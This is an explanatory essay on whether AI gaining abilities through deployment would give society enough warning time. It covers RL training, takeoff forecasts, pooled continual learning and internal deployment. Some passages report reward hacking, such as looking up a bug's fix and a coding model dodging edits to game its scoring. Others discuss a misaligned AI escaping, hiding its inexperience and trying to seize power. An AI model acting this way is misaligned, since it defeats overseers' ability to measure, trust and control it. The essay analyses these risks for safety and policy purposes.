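# How much warning would society get if AI had to learn through deployment?

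## How AI models gain abilities, and what warning time means

Modern AI models acquire most of their abilities before the public can use them. A company trains a model on an enormous body of text, trains it further on practice tasks, tests it and releases it. Deployment is the use of the model by people and firms after release. Many forecasts treat it as the stage at which finished abilities start to earn money. Since about 2025, though, several writers have argued that models will also have to gain abilities during deployment, because they can learn most kinds of work only by doing them. If these writers are right, AI can improve no faster than offices, hospitals and ministries adopt it, and society might see a dangerous ability developing well before it is fully formed. Others think that learning on the job could end in a sudden jump in ability, or that companies will find a way to avoid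 the need for it. Much of the disagreement is about how models gain abilities.

### Pretraining, practice and release

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, are numbers that encode everything the model can do, and training a model means changing its weights.

Pretraining is the first stage of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, it exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples, runs for weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the examples are text, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct prediction more likely. Predicting that much text well requires a fair amount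 of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning, so the model picks these up in the process.

Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The model tries a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever the better attempts did. Laboratories build or buy artificial workplaces, called RL environments, for this practice. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe typical examples. In one, the model gets a software project with a bug in it. It can edit files and run commands, and the grader is a set of automatic tests. In another, it gets a copy of Excel and must turn raw data into a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference answer. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000 to create, and Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, estimates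 that a laboratory then spends about $2,400 on computing to train on it.

Good training tasks are hard to make. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the algorithm can't compare successes with failures and the model learns nothing, so builders look for tasks that the current model passes at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. The grader must also be hard to fool. The people Barber and Denain spoke to worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns the score without doing the job, for instance by looking up a bug's fix in the project's later history. Mathematics and coding came first partly because a machine can check the answers and the setting is cheap to reproduce. Laboratories have since moved to office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

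Once the company releases the model, its weights stay frozen and it stops learning. According to Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*, telling a chatbot that it did well changes nothing in the network, and what looks like memory of earlier chats is a separate store of notes that the system consults. Developers freeze the weights because new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and because hostile users could easily corrupt a model that updated itself on every conversation.

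Notes are a poor substitute for learning, as the podcast host Patel (2025) illustrates with a music lesson in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most work as well as people.) A student tries the saxophone once, fails, and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. No student learns the instrument this way, however good the notes become. Developers do train later versions of their models on user feedback, so models already learn something from deployment, usually after a delay. The delay can be short. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which sells programming software, retrains its coding model on users' reactions and can ship a new version every five hours.

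### Records of work and descriptions of work

The case for learning through deployment starts from the fact that training text records some jobs much better than others. Programs are text, so the internet holds an immense record of programming, and a model that predicts the next line of a program is already writing one. Most jobs leave no comparable record. A difficult negotiation may leave a signed agreement, some press reports and a chapter in a memoir, but almost nothing about what each side offered and in what order, what a negotiator noticed and chose not to mention, or how the other party reacted. A model can learn from such material to write a sensible essay about bargaining, but that is a different skill from bargaining.

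Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, compares the usual method to training a chess program on commentary but never on games. He also gives the example of Dominion, a game with plenty of strategy advice online, which Claude, Anthropic's model, writes about well but plays unremarkably. The same gap between written material and practice exists in office work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), whose author doubts that missing data will hold AI back for long, gives the example of a dataset that contains finished financial models but not the steps analysts took to build them.

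RL environments could largely fill the gap for spreadsheets. But Jackson and colleagues found that even in coding, the person who gives the instructions is much harder to simulate than the computer that carries them out. A negotiation consists almost entirely of dealing with another person, and there is no automatic test for a good deal. Reed and several others therefore think the missing practice has to come from real customers and real consequences. Reed admits that part of his case is a guess, and the line between recorded and unrecorded work is less clear than his examples suggest, because emails, court transcripts and recorded calls capture some of how work is done. Laboratories can also pay people to record more of it. For example, OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

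### Slow to spread, or slow to exist

People who expect AI to change the economy gradually may mean either of two things, and the difference matters a great deal for safety.

They may mean that abilities spread slowly once they exist. Economists call the spread of a technology through firms and households diffusion. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, recount in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that productivity across American manufacturing lagged the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. Firms had the technology but had not yet put it to full use. The researchers warn against relying on the comparison, since software travels over the internet and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

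They may instead mean deployment-bound growth, in which the abilities cannot exist, even in a laboratory, until models have done the work and somebody has collected the results. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, insists on this distinction and calls slow diffusion an excuse. He argues that firms hire strangers all the time, at some risk and expense. A model with the full abilities of a good employee would be easier to take on, he says, because it could read the company's files in minutes and a firm could copy one that had already worked well. If firms hold back, he concludes, the models lack something, above all the ability to learn how a particular workplace operates.

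Suppose a laboratory builds a model that out-bargains any diplomat. If slow adoption is the only source of delay, the model has its full ability from the first day. Foreign ministries may take ten years to adopt it, but the laboratory or a single buyer could use it at once. If models can gain such an ability only through deployment, earlier versions must first take part in many real negotiations, where the people on the other side have a chance to notice them improving. Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction for policy. Governments can base labour and education measures on visible economic effects, but they have to base safety measures on the abilities themselves, since a dangerous ability may matter before it is in wide use.

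Figures on slow adoption, however solid, therefore do little to support the hopeful view. They measure how quickly firms take up existing AI, not what a laboratory may already have. The answer may also differ by skill. Reed makes an exception for coding, because an AI company is its own customer there and can gather the experience internally.

### Warning time and response time

Warning time is the time between a recognisable sign of danger and the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. Response time is the time society needs to notice the sign, agree on what it means and act. The sign may be a test score or a measurement inside a laboratory, or it may be a warning shot, which is an early, visible AI failure that shows a larger danger before it arrives. A warning is useful only if warning time exceeds response time.

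Three years of warning can be too little. If a warning sign appears in January 2030 and the danger point is January 2033, legislators could start work the same day and still be too late. Passing a law might take them two years, and its requirements might take another year and a half to start. The rules would then take effect in July 2033, six months after the danger point. This example is optimistic because it allows no time for noticing the sign or arguing about it. A year of argument would make the rules a year and a half late.

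In the same calculation, if AI's abilities grew half as fast between the sign and the danger point, warning time would double to six years, leaving society two and a half years to spare. A sign that came one year earlier would turn the half-year shortfall into a half-year margin. Legislators could also respond faster by agreeing in advance on what counts as a sign. Sarma and colleagues recommend such triggers for government planning, such as AI systems finishing software projects of several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research.

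Noticing new AI abilities and agreeing on how to respond take longer than one might expect. Sarma and colleagues report that the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, needed two updates that year because AI abilities were advancing too fast for an annual report to track. Agreement is slow for an understandable reason, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may impose useless or harmful rules, while those who wait for proof may leave people unprotected.

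### Slow, visible, correctable

The hopeful view of learning through deployment consists of three claims about how AI abilities would grow. Growth would be slow, which would lengthen warning time. It would be visible to outsiders, who cannot begin to respond until they see it. It would also be correctable, so action would still work once taken. People usually make these claims together, but any one of them can be true without the others.

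A model's abilities can grow slowly without the public knowing. A model could spend five years learning logistics for two or three armed forces under secrecy agreements. Its progress would be gradual and depend wholly on real use, but the public would learn nothing of it. Internal deployment has the same effect on a smaller scale. This is a laboratory's use of a model in its own work before releasing it, or instead of releasing it. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel notes that Anthropic had been using its Mythos model internally since February and released it to the public only in June, so for four months the model did real work that outsiders could not observe.

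Even when society can see an AI model's abilities grow, that growth can be impossible to reverse. For example, some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Researchers everywhere can then test the model and find its faults, but the developer cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it.

Fast growth can also be correctable, as Cursor's five-hour cycle shows. At one point, training taught its model, Composer, to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the scoring never penalised code that the model had not written. Uncorrected, the habit would have sharply reduced how much editing it did. Jackson and colleagues caught the problem through monitoring and changed the scoring. They could do so because Cursor controlled the model and its engineers were tracking a metric that revealed the fault.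 Neither condition is certain to hold for a more serious fault.

### Three positions

Reed and others who share his view expect most abilities to arrive only as fast as the economy adopts AI, which would give society time to notice and correct problems. Patel thinks that once models achieve continual learning, meaning they keep learning while in use, copies in every kind of job could pool their lessons in one model and produce what he calls a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He also expects plenty of warning before that happens. Forethought's essay argues that AI doing AI research inside a data centre could set off a software intelligence explosion, which is rapid, accelerating progress without much new hardware. It argues that this could lead to a learning method with very high sample efficiency, meaning it needs very little experience to acquire a skill, and that a few months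 of data would then be enough to learn most of the world's work.

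## The case that progress through deployment would be slow, visible and correctable

The hopeful view comes from two earlier arguments, neither of which assumed that AI would have to learn through deployment. One is a 2018 post called *Takeoff speeds*, in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that weaker AI would transform the world before stronger AI existed. (Takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches people to AI that far exceeds them.) He reasoned that many developers compete to make their systems useful, so by the time one of them builds an extremely capable system, someone has probably built a slightly worse one and used it profitably. People who expected a sudden jump pointed out that human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet human technology is far better. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology,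 whereas AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage.

Christiano also put his view in a form that could be tested. As given in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the present rate, so even "slow" change in this sense would be rapid by today's standards. He expected the process to take only a few years and warned that society could easily mishandle it without preparation. He also thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the change would be fast.

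Christiano is now more worried. When Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked for his assessment in November, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He defines superintelligence as AI much better than people at almost everything. The world economy shows no sign yet of doubling in four years, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and set off explosive growth, the gradual view would fail Christiano's own test.

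The argument's other source is a company policy. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, OpenAI promised to release a series of increasingly powerful systems, so that people and institutions could understand them, adapt and write regulations while the stakes were still low. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company later came to treat AGI as a continuous process and wanted to learn about safety from systems in use, which also suited its business. But gradual release is a choice, and outsiders get a warning from this policy only while the company keeps releasing what it has. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that it might change its plans if the risks of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, and that progress could be quick in the final stages, once AI speeds up its own development.

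If Reed is right, companies have no such choice, because they can't make their models much better at most work without deploying them.

### Why Reed thinks skill needs deployment

Reed argues against the idea of a software intelligence explosion, which he regards as almost the default story of AI progress. In that story, a model surpasses the best people in every field without leaving the data centre, and the rest of the world finds out late. Reed doubts that a model confined to a data centre could learn to cure Alzheimer's disease, design mosquito-sized military drones or run a Fortune 500 company.

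Reed starts from the claim that models become good at what they practise. If some general intelligence were driving their progress, he would expect their skills to rise more evenly than they do. He also points to Mechanize's description of its business, in which one engineer spends about a week building an RL environment to repair one failure observed in a leading model. If practice on some tasks raised ability on all of them, companies would have little reason to work through failures one at a time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responds by analogy with the early days of pretraining, when models began to generalise. As of May 2026, Reed had seen no convincing evidence that RL was producing similar generalisation.

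The next step in the argument is that AI companies lack practice material in most fields. Reed imagines a world where the internet had never existed but AI companies had the same researchers and chips. He guesses that getting their models to today's level at programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, because people would have had to produce all the examples on purpose. He thinks most other jobs are in that position now.

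One obvious answer is to build models that need fewer examples. Reed doubts that the industry's record here is as good as people think, since much of the apparent gain in efficiency seems to have come from better data rather than better algorithms. His more basic objection is that a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency would make ten recorded hours of a skill as useful as ten thousand, but wouldn't help with a skill that has no recorded hours. That objection is decisive only if the relevant record is empty, and Reed himself allows that data may exist in a form that companies can't readily feed to their models. Better sample efficiency could help a lot where a skill has a few recorded hours, or where a similar skill has many.

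Another answer is to simulate the missing experience. Reed has two arguments against this, and the stronger one concerns grading. A model practising in a simulation needs a judge of success, and researchers who lack access to the real skill can't tell whether the judge is reliable. Reed reports that even in programming, where grading is comparatively easy, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test.

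The other argument, which Reed calls more speculative, comes from the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek. They held that a central planner cannot work out the right prices because the necessary information exists only once people choose, buy and refuse. Reed applies this to AI, arguing that nobody can simulate how customers will respond to a new product by collecting facts in advance, because some of those facts don't exist until the product is on sale. His example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He prepares for weeks, but his plans usually fail within minutes because the other players don't behave as he imagined.

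This argument is strongest for activities that consist of dealing with people, such as selling, negotiating and campaigning. It is much weaker for Reed's example of Alzheimer's disease. Whether a drug works depends on biology, which doesn't change while researchers study it. An AI company would need experiments, but it might run them in its own laboratory or a hired one, without deploying its AI across the economy. The experiments would still slow the company down, but outsiders would see much less of its progress.

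Finally, Reed considers the hope that automated researchers could invent a learning method able to pick up any job quickly. He replies that these researchers would have no way to choose between learning methods without a varied set of real problems to test them on, like those evolution had. His critics think a method that works on the problems available inside a laboratory would also work on others.

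### The Goodhart singularity

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a school is judged only by exam results, its teachers will drill pupils for the exam, and the results will rise faster than the pupils' knowledge. Reed thinks an isolated AI improving itself would have the same problem on a large scale.

Suppose a laboratory wants a better negotiator and builds ten thousand simulated buyers. The model's scores improve every week. Some of the improvement is bargaining skill, and some is knowledge of the simulated buyers' habits, such as a tendency to give way after the third refusal. The laboratory can't tell these apart if it tests only on simulated buyers. Automated researchers working from the same scores would keep any change that raised them, whether it improved the model's skill or exploited those habits. The model would seem to the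 laboratory to be approaching superintelligence, but it would disappoint its first real customers.

Reed concludes from this, half in jest, that a misaligned AI (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) that had improved itself in isolation would badly misjudge the world it escaped into and soon start losing. If that is right, the first attempts by such a system to seize power would probably fail in public and serve as warning shots. This assumes, though, that the system doesn't notice its own inexperience. A more careful one would wait and learn, perhaps by doing ordinary paid work.

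Reed's exceptions go beyond coding to some marketing, communications and legal work. He also accepts that a company could avoid its customers by building factories and paying workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but he still counts this as deployment because it would be slow and expensive. He suggests that the winning strategy may even be for AI companies to take over whole industries one at a time and run them from end to end. Learning would still run at the pace of real business, but it could be less visible because the AI company would own the business and could keep the results to itself.

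Reed warns that he advances his essay's claims "often flippantly", and he invites readers to discount them because he would like them to be true. He also thinks the world will almost certainly look abnormal within 50 years. Patel, whose writing on deployment Reed cites as a forerunner, has moved towards faster forecasts. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintains that weak learning abilities make today's models less productive, but he expects superintelligence by 2030.

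### Ordinary jobs before research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reached a similar conclusion in 2025 for different reasons. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI will be able to take over much ordinary work before it can take over research, and that automating ordinary work will also be worth more. They do not claim that models can learn a job only by doing it.

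The argument about money rests on American labour productivity (output per hour worked), which grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. In official statistics, privately funded research and development (R&D) accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of this. Erdil and Barnett add roughly as much again for public research, which is smaller but benefits more people, for a total of 0.4 points, about a fifth of the growth. Investment in equipment and other capital explains about half, and better management, learning by doing and the spread of know-how explain much of the rest. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so an AI that could do either would earn its owner far more from general work.

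This is a good argument about where revenue will come from, but a weaker guide to what AI companies will automate first. A company that expects automated AI research to put it ahead of every rival has a strong reason to start with research, whatever research contributes to national productivity. It also knows that work better than any other kind.

To show that research is hard to automate, Erdil and Barnett took the official American list of a medical scientist's 14 job tasks and judged which ones need only abstract reasoning (language, logic and mathematics). They counted six, including writing articles and applying for grants. Only one of the five most important tasks was among them. The other four include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. Erdil and Barnett then had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations the same way and found a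 similar pattern. They admit that the classifications are guesses, but hardly anyone would dispute that medical scientists do physical work.

AI research needs no tissue samples, so the argument for slow progress there relies on a different bottleneck. Progress takes both ideas and experiments, and experiments need computing power. Whether many more automated researchers could greatly speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips depends on how well ideas can substitute for experiments. Economists measure this with an elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 1 or more, output can grow without limit as one input increases, even if the other is fixed. If σ is less than 1, output hits a ceiling. In the standard formula, with both inputs starting at equal weight, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the starting level. For labour and machinery in American manufacturing, Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate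 of 0.7. If that value held for AI research, even unlimited researchers would make progress only about five times as fast.

But the formula is very sensitive. At 0.9 the ceiling is 512, which would be an explosion by any standard. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research and say their evidence is poor. They lean towards a bottleneck because moderate values are common elsewhere in the economy, and because the computing power used for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that one drives the other.

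From this they conclude that takeoff will be "diffuse and salient", meaning that automation will spread across a large share of the economy instead of staying within research, and that most people will notice, chiefly because many will lose their jobs. They expect several disruptive waves of automation before AI causes explosive growth or large gains in human lifespan, and they think these waves will profoundly change public opinion. They therefore consider it a mistake to plan for the arrival of transformative AI as though voters would still feel about AI as they did in 2025.

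Evidence is mixed on how much notice each wave would give. The research organisation METR has found evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding at a kind of task to almost always succeeding within a few years. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) presents newer findings against such rapid surges. If METR is right, workers in particular occupations could get little warning even in a diffuse takeoff.

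### Erdil's forecast in 2025 and now

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median forecast of about 20 years from April 2025 until the full automation of remote work, meaning all work that people can do from home. He gave it a 30 percent chance of happening within ten years.

Erdil reached his conclusion partly by extrapolating revenue. Remote work pays perhaps $20 trillion a year in wages worldwide. If the sales of NVIDIA, the main supplier of AI chips, kept growing at their average rate, they would reach that figure in seven or eight years. Erdil thought a slowdown was much more likely, as happened with internet companies. Their revenue doubled every year through the 1990s, but its growth rate fell tenfold after the dotcom crash.

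A calculation about computing power also suggested that progress would be slow. Erdil assumed that AI would at first need about as much computing power as the human brains it replaces. He estimated that one brain performs 10^15 operations per second, or about 10^25 for everyone alive. All of NVIDIA's data-centre chips together managed about 4 × 10^21 at the end of 2024, less than a thousandth of that. At current rates of improvement and with spending of $10 trillion a year, the world would have about ten times the human total in 20 years. The estimate for the brain is very rough, and the assumption of equal efficiency is even rougher. If AI used computing power a hundred times more efficiently than a brain, it could match human brains much sooner.

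He gave about a 10 percent chance that, sometime in the following decade, software progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months without much new hardware. Besides the shortage of computing for experiments, he cited a shortage of real-world data, where his view overlaps with Reed's. He also observed that many software improvements work only at large scale, so researchers can't discover them on small machines.

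Erdil and his co-author on the broad-automation essay then left for Mechanize, which Fortune described as a start-up aiming at the world's entire $60 trillion wage bill. That gave them a commercial interest in the claim that most of AI's value lies in automating ordinary work, though they had argued this before they left. Erdil has since moved to Google DeepMind, and his views have shifted some way towards those of his opponents. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought him together in late November with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is now 2040. In 2025 he gave about a 10 percent chance to an event similar to a software-only singularity within ten years. He now gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to a software-only singularity within three years, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent.

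Expectations have shifted considerably since Patel's 2025 interview with Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu. In that interview, Besiroglu said that an AI finishing an unfamiliar game from the online store Steam would be a substantial reason to change his mind. Erdil now expects AI that can beat any game on Steam in 2027. He still disagrees with Kokotajlo about the odds, but Patel, who had expected a debate, was surprised by how much they agreed on. Both think society has no adequate plan for either outcome.

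### The order of automation in 2026

In mathematics, AI has reversed the order that Erdil and Barnett forecast. They expected it to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it mastered research. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed was among the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, to 76,000. Other proofs have followed quickly, some from Google.

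The AI companies had expected less. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* predicted "very small discoveries" for 2026 and more significant ones from 2028.

Ordinary work looked very different that year. MIT FutureTech noted in April that AI was still failing at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects. In July, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quoted the head of economics as seeing no significant effect of AI on the American labour market.

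Erdil and Barnett can fairly reply that they wrote about automating research jobs completely, and that they had already named mathematical reasoning and coding as the parts most open to automation. Nobody has automated the medical scientist's job, and the robots it would require are far from ready. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but compete with human workers on cost in only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent.

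The research that matters most for warning time, though, is AI research, which looks more like mathematics and programming than medicine. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) raised its estimate of the probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to a little under 30, because AI had begun to complete enormous programming jobs whose results were easy and cheap to check. It forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on jobs of this sort that would take a person years or even decades.

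How easily work can be checked predicts the order of events better than whether it is an ordinary job or research. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same way as a student exercise. It is much harder for a machine to establish whether a freelance designer's client is satisfied. AI research falls in between, because the speed of code is easy to measure and the value of a research direction is not.

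This pattern fits Reed's theory quite well. He says that models need a source of true signal, and in mathematics a computer can provide one without customers. But the pattern also makes his theory somewhat less reassuring than he thinks, because a laboratory can privately train any skill that a machine can check, including some dangerous ones. Breaking into a computer system is the clearest example, since an attack on a test network either succeeds or fails. The first signs of such skills would appear in internal deployment, which Reed suggests may be getting too much attention from policymakers.

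The prediction that takeoff would be salient has fared a little better than the prediction about order. Merchant (2026), in *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, describes American workers growing more hostile to AI and saying so openly, even though AI has made far more of them miserable than it has put out of work. Erdil and Barnett expected opinion to turn because people lost their jobs. It has begun to turn without widespread job losses, which may mean that the public reacts sooner than they thought. However, the anger is about conditions at work, so it doesn't show how close AI is to a dangerous ability.

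### Slow adoption is a different argument

Readers often group these writers with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* also predicts gradual change. Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on diffusion, the spread of abilities that already exist. Reed complains that writers who stress diffusion have never clearly explained why superintelligence would have to wait for diffusion.

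The two theories make different predictions about software, and both can be right. Reed would expect AI to become good at programming early, and it has. In a 2026 essay discussed by Willison (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't, even though no profession is better suited to disruption by AI. *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, in Chicago Booth Review, similarly explains that AI can take over many tasks within a job without eliminating the job. Someone who watched only employment among programmers would have underestimated how good AI had become at programming.

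### What the authors argue for and what they assume

The authors differ in how much of the hopeful view they actually defend.

| | Slow | Visible | Correctable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano in 2018 | Argued, but "slow" meant a few years | Argued: weaker AI transforms the economy first | Possible if people prepare |
| OpenAI in 2023 | A company policy, with a fast ending possible | A result of that policy | Argued: mistakes cost less while stakes are low |
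| Reed | Argued at length | Mostly assumed to follow from deployment | Assumed, apart from the power of data holders |
| Erdil and Barnett | Argued from bottlenecks | Argued from the order of automation | Assumed to follow from changed opinion |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Argued for adoption, not for abilities | True of AI in use only | Relies on slow adoption |

The claim that progress would be correctable is the least argued of the three. Reed comes closest to explaining how correction would work when he discusses who owns the data. If models can improve only by learning from real work, then hospitals, manufacturers and armies control something that AI companies need, and he thinks they should use that power, as Ukraine is already doing with its battlefield data. They could attach safety conditions when they sell their data, but each would gain by selling before its competitors, and an AI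 company that bought businesses in an industry could use their data without agreeing to any conditions.

Erdil and Barnett reasonably assume that a public shaken by job losses would want different policies, but they don't say which ones. People who have lost work to AI might demand limits on what companies can build, but they might equally demand redundancy pay or a rule that a human must sign every document. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. The subtitle of Patel's episode with him and Kokotajlo is the remark that, if a pause came now, people still wouldn't understand what was at stake.

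## The case that learning on the job could bring a sudden and widespread jump

Reed thinks it would be "great news" if AI had to learn through deployment, and he cites Patel, who agrees that models will have to learn most jobs by doing them. But Patel's forecast is much less reassuring. He expects this learning to happen quickly once a model can learn on the job as well as a person does, because a model can work in a great many places at once. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", the phrase Reed cites.

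### One model learning every job

Patel first made the argument in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He thinks people are useful at work less because of their raw intelligence than because they can build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice. His video editors, for example, became very good without anyone designing exercises for them, because they noticed what his audience liked and adjusted.

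Suppose a model could do the same, and a company put copies of it to work as bookkeepers, paralegals and dispatchers. Each copy would get better at its own job, as a new employee does. Unlike human employees, the copies could combine what they had learned, so the combined model would have practised every job that any copy had done. Patel thinks such a system might in effect become a superintelligence quite rapidly, without any further progress in algorithms. The main difference from a software intelligence explosion is that nobody has to invent a better learning method along the way and no AI has to do AI research.

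In December Patel described how the combining might work, an idea he credits to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Copies would do jobs, earn money and bring their lessons back to a central "hive mind". The developer would train the central model on these lessons in batches and send out new copies. The copies could be quite specialised, sharing a core of reasoning ability but each with the knowledge its job requires.

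Reed would object that this takes time, since he says skill comes from interaction with the real world "in serial time", meaning one event after another. Patel's copies work in parallel, so ten thousand copies that each spend a month answering customer complaints gather more than 800 years of experience in that month. Whether this parallel experience can replace serial time depends on how soon the results of the work are known. A copy that handles a complaint may find out within minutes whether the customer is satisfied, but one that approves a mortgage may wait years to learn that it made a mistake, and a million copies would wait just as long. So a jump from pooled learning would probably begin in work with quick feedback, and jobs like lending would follow at closer to the serial pace Reed describes.

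Patel's own writing suggests another limit. At a dinner he attended, a biologist said she had recently had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought the reply missed that the skill depended on how her laboratory prepared its slides, and that the next laboratory would need a different one. If most jobs are full of such local skills, much of what one copy learns will be useless to the others, and pooling will add less than you would expect from the number of copies. The copies could still share more general skills, such as how to get used to an unfamiliar laboratory quickly, and these may be more useful than any of the local ones.

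### A fast learner instead of a finished expert

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has described a similar system. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that the term AGI had misled people. He said it arose in reaction to "narrow" AI, such as chess programs that could do nothing else. Pretraining then made models better at nearly everything at once, which encouraged people to imagine an AI that could already do any job when it left the lab. By that standard, Sutskever said, a human is not an AGI, because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn the rest as they go.

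Sutskever therefore imagines releasing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a brilliant and eager student who doesn't know very much. One copy would become a programmer and another a doctor, and deployment would include a period of trial and error. Patel asked whether superintelligence would then be a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever said yes.

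A system like this would be hard to judge on the day of its release because it would still perform like a beginner. The worrying sign would be how fast it improved, which would take at least two observations some time apart to measure. By the second observation, copies might already be at work in thousands of places.

Patel then described his scenario to Sutskever and asked whether he expected broad deployment to cause an intelligence explosion. Sutskever said only that very rapid economic growth was possible for a time. He said there would be strong pressure to use such efficient workers, but that "the world is just really big" and its parts move at different speeds. He added that regulation might slow deployment, and that countries with friendlier rules would grow faster. If so, a government that slowed deployment to give itself time to watch the effects would fall behind countries that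 did not.

Sutskever also called gradual release an inherent part of any plan, even a plan to go straight to superintelligence. He had come to see it as more important because most people, including most who work on AI, can't imagine very powerful systems until they see them. Yet his own company, SSI, raised about $8 billion in its first 28 months and released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported a rumour that the company was about to launch a model that updates its weights while reading a document. No launch followed, and FutureSearch gives a 42 percent chance that SSI will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028. If a company this quiet did build a fast learner, most people would first hear of it when it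 started work.

### Switching on learning in models already at work

Reed expects abilities to grow as fast as firms adopt AI, but firms can adopt it before it can learn on the job. They are already connecting models with frozen weights to their files, email and customer records. If a developer found a good way for these models to learn on the job, it could send the method out as an update. Copies in all those firms could start learning in the same week, because the slow years of adoption would already be over.

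*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a post from early 2026, explains why such a jump is at least conceivable. An overhang is a stock of unused potential that one missing piece would release. Today's models have two kinds of memory, the weights and the context window, and both are far better than a person's. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, and it can hold a 300-page book word for word. But nothing passes from the window to the weights, so a model resembles a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

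Google researchers have built small models that partly make this connection. Their Titans design includes a memory module that changes its own weights during use in response to surprising input. A later design called Hope has parts that update at different speeds, so that new learning can pass into the slower, more stable parts. In one experiment, models learned two languages with few written records, Manchu and then Kalamang. An ordinary model lost its Manchu once it started learning Kalamang, while a version with three speeds of memory did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language. The models in this work had at most about 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and it is unclear whether the methods will work at a larger scale.

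Cost will probably determine where such methods appear first. A developer can serve thousands of users cheaply from one set of weights, but would lose that saving if each user's copy changed separately. The post therefore predicts that developers will begin with updates computed offline and shared among many users, or with custom weights for companies large enough to pay for them. Such shared updates are already a simple form of pooled learning, and Cursor's five-hour retraining cycle is a modest example. The cheapest way to introduce continual learning is therefore close to what Patel's scenario requires.

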